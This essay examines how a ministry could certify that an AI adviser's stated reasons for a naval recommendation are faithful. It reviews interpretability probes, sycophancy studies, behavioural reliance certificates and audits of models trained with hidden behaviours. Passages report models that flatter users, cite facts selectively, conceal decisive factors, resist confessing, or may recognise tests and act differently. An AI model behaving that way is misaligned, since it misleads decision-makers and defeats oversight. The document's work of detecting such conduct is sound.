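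A polygraph measures heart rate, which is only a side effect of lying, and anxiety can produce the same response in an honest person. Activations are part of the computation that produces the AI's advice, and a certifier can change them to see what happens. Probes only read activations, so they are more like the polygraph. Field studies of the polygraph had great difficulty establishing who was really lying, but researchers who study a model can create test cases in which they know the truth.

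These differences make a useful certificate more achievable than a useful polygraph screening programme. But the error rates are still missing, and training a model against an inspection tool would be a countermeasure too.

### Does technical detail persuade people?

The minister might also give the certificate too much weight because it looks scientific. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) studied a similar effect by giving people good or bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant facts about the brain.

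One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, but this information doesn't help explain the effect.

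Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 people without training in neuroscience, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the untrained people and the students, but not to the experts, and it made good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

Later studies broadly confirm the effect but disagree about the details. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students. In the first, irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations, and adding brain images made no further difference. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, also find little evidence that brain images have undue influence. Follow-up work described in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* suggests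 that the length of the explanations isn't the cause either.

In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues repeated the study online with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. In their classroom experiment, 887 students rated explanations of the finding about shared knowledge, and adding the neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople. That effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing something was.

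So attaching an attribution graph to the certificate probably wouldn't impress the minister into accepting it. I find it more worrying that people were poor at telling good explanations from empty ones. In the online study, good explanations scored an average of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, on a scale from −3 to 3, and even some experts rated the empty ones highly. A certificate can be empty in the same way. "The stated reasons are faithful because our inspection found no unfaithfulness" is uninformative unless the reader knows how often the inspection detects unfaithfulness when it is present.

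These experiments are about human psychology, so they only suggest how people might respond to explanations of AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) criticises trying to win users' trust with simplified accounts of what a model did. It cites a review of 34 systems in which most explanations were shallow. But a poor explanation may still fail to persuade anyone. A direct test for certificates could copy the neuroscience design. Officials would read well-supported and circular certificates, some with an irrelevant attribution graph attached, and then decide whether to follow the advice. Those decisions would matter more than how the officials rated the certificates.

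### Reports written from the wrong evidence

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how irrelevant evidence from inside a model affects the reports that a language model writes. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy, such as articles of the EU AI Act, from 11 documents. Each report had to identify who has which obligations and cite evidence for its findings. The internal evidence described the activations of an even smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the same passages.

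Qwen wrote about every passage under ten conditions, which produced 600 reports:

- It received the passage alone, or the passage with surface evidence, which consisted mainly of key sentences from the text.
- Four conditions each added one kind of internal evidence. These were labelled features, words that Gemma's activations pointed towards at intermediate layers, the effects of pushing its activations in a chosen direction, and short descriptions of the activations in sentences.
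- Another used feature labels that no person had reviewed.
- The last three used all four kinds of internal evidence together, the same package with the surface evidence added, or a package of internal evidence from a different passage. Yoo didn't tell Qwen about the swap.

Reviewers wrote their own briefs on the passages before seeing any reports. They then scored 240 reports from four of the conditions for grounding and misuse, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Grounding measures how well a report ties its main claims to the text of the passage. Misuse measures how much a report overinterprets internal evidence or relies on irrelevant evidence, so lower scores are better.

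| Evidence added to the passage | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Replacing surface evidence with internal evidence raised citations from 3.87 to 10.13 per report. The reports looked better supported, but their grounding score fell from 4.52 to 3.25, falling for 53 of the 60 passages. Reports given evidence from the wrong passage had almost as many citations, at 9.65 per report. Of those 60 reports, 39 were largely correct but badly misused the evidence (scoring at least 4 for both correctness and misuse). Only three of the 39 warned that their evidence was weak.

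Qwen's instructions were to treat the passage as the main authority and to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding. Yet it cited 93 percent of the feature labels in the internal package, and 96 percent when they came from the wrong passage. Labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" fit almost any AI policy. In a separate test, Yoo changed activations at different places in Gemma to see whether its answers to simple policy questions would change. For one of two types of question, changing a couple of layers at the end of the prompt had an effect, but it disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt, and Yoo found no effect for the other type. These results give very little causal support to reports that cite so many labels.

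Combining both kinds of evidence gave the most useful reports, but the combined evidence had about seven times as many entries as the surface evidence alone, so we can't tell what caused the improvement. The misuse scores largely reflect what Qwen received, because reports based on surface evidence had no internal evidence to misuse and every report based on the wrong passage scored 5. The correctness scores are somewhat noisy, since two reviewers scoring a subset of 20 passages gave identical scores 48 percent of the time, though they were within one point 91 percent of the time.

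The biggest limit for the minister's purposes is that the report writer was a small language model. Yoo didn't test whether people would make the same mistake, and a stronger model might notice the swap. The task was also easier than the ship case in that Qwen could still get the right answer from the passage when its evidence was worthless. The briefing file doesn't show whether the note decided the recommendation, so an analyst who received the wrong internal evidence couldn't find the answer there instead.

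Yoo's swap would make a good routine check for a certifier. A supervisor could occasionally give analysts the internal evidence from a different recommendation without telling them. If they still concluded that fuel, a submarine and a storm had produced the advice, their reports would not depend on the evidence. The substitute evidence would best come from other naval files, because they would also contain plausible features for fuel and storms.

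### Relying on engineers and auditors

Someone might object that this standard is too high. Ministers cross bridges without checking the engineers' calculations and sign accounts they couldn't audit themselves. They couldn't do their jobs if they had to understand every piece of expert work they rely on.

Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, which is psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, which is practical dependence on its consistent and checkable performance. Reliance doesn't require knowing how the system works. They therefore want experts to test and certify what AI systems do, instead of offering users explanations after the fact. Naval standoffs are too rare to give the adviser a long record, but the ministry can apply the same idea to the inspection, which it can test on as many invented files as it can write.

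Engineers have the kind of track record that Goldman values, because anyone can see whether a bridge is standing, and an engineer whose bridge collapses can expect an investigation. The minister's confidence rests on these facts, not on the calculations. Auditors get weaker feedback, since false accounts can go unnoticed for years, but a company that has invented its profits may eventually run out of cash. A false certificate about the adviser's reasons may never be exposed. The minister's reliance on engineers is therefore a good model for certificates only if someone keeps testing the certifiers on cases with known answers.

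A better version of the reply is that ministers already act on advice from people whose motives nobody certifies, so even a weak certificate would be better than none. That might be true if the minister changed nothing else, but an honest but weak certificate can be worse than none if it leads the minister to drop other checks. Suppose that by questioning the adviser and asking staff for a second opinion, the minister would discover 30 of every 100 decisive undisclosed factors. If a certificate based on a tool that detects only 20 percent made that work seem unnecessary, and the minister stopped doing it, 80 of the 100 factors would go undetected instead of 70. This is the false sense of security that the National Research Council feared.

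### A certificate with its error rates

A certificate for the ships could combine tests of listed factors with a search of the model's internals for any others. All the results in this draft are invented.

> We tested whether anything missing from the adviser's stated reasons decided its recommendation to withdraw the two ships. The private secretary's note, the order of the pages and the officer's remark about the tanks were not decisive, alone or in combination. We also searched the model's internal computation and found no other decisive factor, but this search makes mistakes. In a sealed test on 100 naval briefing files, it missed 10 of 50 hidden factors and raised 5 false alarms on the 50 files that had none. We assume that about 1 recommendation in 10 has a decisive factor that is neither in the stated reasons nor among the three we tested. After a clean search, we put the chance of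 such a factor here at about 1 in 40. It could be as high as 1 in 20, or higher if our assumption is too low. The sealed test used notes from officials, misleading summaries and two habits that the model had learned in training, and we do not know how often the search misses other kinds of factor. Our findings apply only to the model version and the file identified below. We did not check whether fuel is low, whether a submarine is nearby or whether the ships should leave.

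The range comes from the size of the sealed test. If the search catches 40 of 50 hidden factors, its true detection rate could reasonably be from 66 to 90 percent. Five false alarms in 50 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3 to 22 percent. At the worse end of both ranges, the chance that a hidden factor is present despite a pass is about 4.6 percent, or roughly 1 in 20. A larger test would narrow the range, but it would not correct for differences between the invented files and the real one.

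The error rates should be on the page the minister reads, because few ministers will look for them in an annex. The certifier should keep the attribution graph and make it available for other experts to examine. The neuroscience experiments only mildly support withholding it from the minister, but the minister loses nothing, because they can't interpret the graph.

If the search raises an alarm, the certifier should state in the certificate that about half of such alarms are false, name the suspected factor and report what happened when they tested it. If the certifier has never run a sealed test, they should state that too, and the minister should assume that an undisclosed factor is about as likely as it was before the search.

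## Checks that do not depend on reading the model's internals

Sealed tests and inspections take a lot of work just to establish why the adviser recommended withdrawal, and a practical minister may not care about the answer. On this view, a leader needs good reasons, whether or not those reasons produced the advice. An officer can read the fuel gauges, naval intelligence can review the submarine report, and a forecaster can assess the storm. If all three reasons are true and justify leaving, the ships should leave, whatever the private secretary wrote.

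Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give this objection its best support. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person check the answer, and they call its faithfulness "largely irrelevant". For example, a user told only that a maze has a way through must trust the AI system or solve the maze. If the system also highlights a path, the user can check that it leads to the exit, however the system found it. They list 29 results from experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone in only five, and in all five the explanation let people check the answer. Most of the other explanations described how the system had reached its answer.

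*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a 2026 paper, reports that consulting AI made people's choices less polarised on average, and more accurate where there was a right answer, even though the models were somewhat sycophantic. This is further reassurance, but the paper doesn't rule out harm where a person's identity or ego is at stake, as it may well be for a minister who has publicly committed to a policy.

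### What checking the facts leaves out

An adviser can mislead with true reasons by choosing which ones to give. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated users who start undecided between two hypotheses and talk to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round the chatbot sees two pieces of evidence and passes one on. In one version it never says anything false, but it sometimes picks the item that best supports the opinion the user just expressed. The simulated users reason perfectly by the rules of probability. They still became 99 percent confident of the false hypothesis more often than users of an impartial chatbot, even when their chatbot selected evidence this way only one time in ten. Warning them about sycophancy reduced the problem but did not remove it.

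A similar calculation applies to the minister's three reasons. Suppose the briefing file contains 20 independent facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of favouring withdrawal if withdrawal is right, and a 40 percent chance if it is wrong. If the adviser picks three facts at random and all three favour withdrawal, the odds that withdrawal is right are multiplied by (0.6 / 0.4)³, or about 3.4. If the adviser instead looks for three facts that favour withdrawal, it will find them more than 99 percent of the time whether or not withdrawal is right, so the odds hardly change even if staff confirm all three. Real facts are not equally important, and empty tanks would settle the matter however the adviser chose its reasons.

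Staff could search the file for reasons to stay, but they may not have time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that military recommendations from AI are hard to verify independently under time pressure. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger in targeting, where a system filters out the alternatives and leaves the commander one target to approve. In the ship case, staff can check the fuel in minutes, but checking the submarine report could take days, and no instrument measures whether leaving would embolden the other side. A certificate of faithfulness would not verify that judgement either, but a minister who has to take it on trust has more reason to ask what produced it.

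A hidden influence will also affect later advice. If the adviser bends to the minister's wishes, it may do so again next month, when the reasons for withdrawal are weaker. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people predict how a system will generalise. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, expects that design alone will never fully remove sycophancy from military AI systems, and also recommends user training and procedures.

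The objection is right that staff should check the facts first. If the tanks are nearly empty, nobody needs a certificate. In less clear cases, the minister also needs to know whether the adviser would have said the same to someone who wanted the ships to stay. The ministry can find that out without looking inside the model.

### Asking the adviser again

A behavioural check changes the input and compares the recommendations, as hint experiments do. *SWAY* (2026) measures sycophancy by reversing the user's stated opinion while keeping the facts the same. The certifier could reverse the opinion in the private secretary's note, make three other changes, and run the adviser repeatedly on each version of the file.

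| Change | If "withdraw" becomes much less common | If the advice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the note | The note influenced the advice, and was decisive if "keep" is now the usual answer | The note made little difference to this recommendation |
| Reverse the note, so that the minister wants the ships to stay | The advice depends on what the minister wants | A minister who disagreed would probably have got the same advice |
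| Give the ships full tanks | Low fuel influenced the advice | Fuel had no influence, or the other reasons were enough without it |
| Put "keep" before "withdraw" in the question | The order of the options influenced the advice | The order made little difference |

Removing the note and reversing it can give different results. Suppose the adviser recommends withdrawal in 16 of 20 runs on the original file, 15 of 20 without the note, and 7 of 20 with the note reversed. The note was not decisive, because the adviser would usually have recommended withdrawal without it. But a minister who wanted the ships to stay would probably have received the opposite advice. The strong certificate ("no undisclosed factor was decisive") could therefore be true of an adviser that usually tells ministers what they want to hear.

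If the advice changes when a note gives the minister's preference, the adviser could be flattering the minister, or it may have treated the preference as a sign that the minister knew something, perhaps about talks with the other side. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models often move towards an answer asserted in the prompt, whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's own belief, and that they move further when the source seems reliable. A certifier could attribute the same preference to a junior clerk and see whether the effect shrinks. In both cases the adviser has failed to disclose the note's influence, but the ministry would fix the two problems differently.

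Not every shift is harmful. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the meaning of a shift depends on whether the user's opinion and the model's original answer were correct. If the adviser would have wrongly recommended keeping the ships in the strait without the note, the note improved its advice. Nobody knows the right answer for the standoff, so the ministry would need exercises with known solutions to learn whether the adviser's deference usually helps or hurts.

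The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. If p and q are the probabilities of "withdraw" on the two versions, the certifier needs roughly

n = 7.8 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A drop from 80 to 50 percent takes about 36 runs of each, but a drop from 80 to 76 percent takes about 1,700. Decisive factors are therefore usually cheap to detect, unless the adviser was nearly undecided.

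Smaller effects still matter when a model makes many decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested for them in hiring, lending and university admissions, using 766 to 2,500 cases per factor. In one loan application, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as insurmountable in one response and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

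This example also weakens the case for checking only the facts. A naval adviser could call the same fuel level dangerous or adequate depending on the note, and an officer who read the gauges would find the reported figure correct both times.

Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 cases from each task and propose factors that might affect the decisions. The search found known biases, such as gender and race, and some that earlier manual analyses had not covered, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. A certifier could use the same method to find more factors to test on the briefing file.

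### A certificate based on behaviour

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, have built a "reliance certificate" entirely from behavioural tests. It rates how widely a model's choice between two options holds up. They get a reference answer from the model and then ask it roughly 30 more questions in four tiers. The rating depends on the first tier in which the answer reverses.

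| Tier | Questions | Example for the ships | Category if the answer first reverses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same question, 10 times | No change | No Warrant |
| 1 | About four equivalent rewordings | Ask which option is worse | No Warrant |
| 2 | Eight more specific contexts | Patrol ships with a tanker nearby | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | Eight wider or related contexts | Ships in any disputed waters | Basic Warrant |

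A recommendation that never reverses gets Strong Warrant. Conditional Warrant can be useful to the minister because it identifies a detail that matters. If the answer changes when a tanker is nearby, the minister should ask where the tanker is.

A single reversal fails a tier. If the adviser recommends withdrawal in 80 percent of runs, the chance that ten repetitions all agree is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the adviser would probably get No Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc defend this strictness by arguing that such variation may mean the two options are close. They also show that a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for the tests. Two models reported 100 percent confidence in their answers on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both failed the first two tiers.

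To validate the method, Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 recommendation prompts on everyday and professional choices. They showed people 24 of the altered questions beside the originals, and the majority classified 23 as intended, for instance as narrower or wider. They also tested six models on 40 prompts whose categories experts had set or confirmed beforehand. For five of the models, the certificates followed the expected upward trend from No Warrant to Strong Warrant. The exception was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that got No Warrant on 36 of the 40 prompts.

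The ordering is better evidence than the individual categories. The certificate matched the experts' category for 30 percent of prompts with GPT-4.1 nano and 60 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best performer. Giving every prompt the same category would have matched 25 percent. On the 100 prompts, people tended to agree more with each other when a model's recommendation had stronger warrant. This association was statistically significant for six of seven models, but people can agree and still be wrong.

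The certificate measures how far a recommendation holds up, and Vardi and Sedoc say it is not meant to explain a model's internal reasoning. If the note stayed in the file throughout, an adviser that always followed the minister's wishes could recommend withdrawal every time and earn Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge a similar problem with "stubborn" models, whose systematic errors persist however many times the model is run.

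They do allow organisations to add their own tests, so the ministry could add one that removes the note. It would first have to decide what a reversal in the advice would mean. If the minister's wishes should have no bearing on naval advice, the decision is the same without the note, and a reversal means No Warrant. If the wishes are legitimate information, removing the note changes the context, and a reversal shows only that the advice depends on them.

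### How the two kinds of check compare

Behavioural checks are much easier for a layperson to follow than interpretability results, because an official or minister can watch the test runs but has to take a finding about the model's internal features on trust.

Internal checks should have the advantage in situations that nobody has tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that behavioural tests show only how a model acts under the tested conditions. A certifier who examines the model's internals might find a general habit, like the hidden goal that Lindsey and colleagues studied, before it affects any advice.

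So far, this advantage has been small in practice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, then measured how often an AI investigator identified the behaviour using different tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 36 percent of the time. The best tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 52 to 58 percent. Tools for reading or changing activations helped on some models but lowered the success rate on those most strongly trained not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a human expert might use internal tools better, but these results still give a certifier little reason to start with the model's internals.

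Behavioural checks are more vulnerable to a model that recognises a test. An adviser that realised the certifier had edited the file might ignore the note and pass. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 76 to 89 percent, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The benchmark does not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test.

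The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same after saying they are being tested. The ministry can make tests harder to recognise by editing real files and mixing them with the adviser's ordinary work. A reversed note that contradicts other documents might still reveal the test.

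*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes of the models' internals could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 70 percent. A certifier could use such a probe to check whether it classifies the edited files as tests more often than the originals. If it does, the certifier should give less weight to a clean result.

Behavioural checks also usually cost less. A reliance certificate takes about 31 short queries and no access to the weights. Long briefing files make each run more expensive, and testing combinations of factors requires many more runs. Four factors have 15 combinations, so 36 runs on each, plus 36 on the original file, makes 576 runs. But these runs need no interpretability experts and can happen in parallel, whereas tracing even a two-page recommendation by hand takes an expert more than a week.

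### A combined procedure

A ministry could use both kinds of check in this order:

1. Staff verify the fuel, the submarine report and the storm, and search the file for reasons to stay.
2. The ministry lists the factors to test, with suggestions from a language model that has read the file but not the recommendation. It also decides what would count as a decisive effect.
3. The certifier removes and reverses the note, tests the other factors alone and in combination, and applies the four tiers of the reliance certificate.
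4. The certifier inspects the model's internals on the original file for factors missing from the list, and on the edited files for signs that the adviser recognised a test.
5. The certifier tests each new suspicion by editing the file if possible, and otherwise by an intervention inside the model.

The behavioural tests come before the internal inspection partly because internal evidence can distract. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator, when given noisy tools, followed false leads and neglected questions that would have worked. If the certifier tests the factors listed in the note first, internal evidence cannot distract them from those tests.

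Internal inspection would mainly provide new suspicions to test. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models had a hidden tendency to criticise AI regulation. An investigator using ordinary conversation exposed this tendency in 1 of 16 attempts. When the investigator could also see the model's features, it succeeded in 8 of 16. Some of those features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers confirmed the tendency. However, two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 without access to the internals.

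To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 70 of every 100 decisive undisclosed factors are on the list and the behavioural tests catch 65 of those 70. If the internal inspection leads the certifier to a fifth of the 30 that are not on the list, the total rises from 65 to 71. The gain is modest, but the six extra factors could include habits that the adviser acquired in training. If the storm leaves the minister only an hour, the certifier should skip the internal inspection and say so on the certificate.
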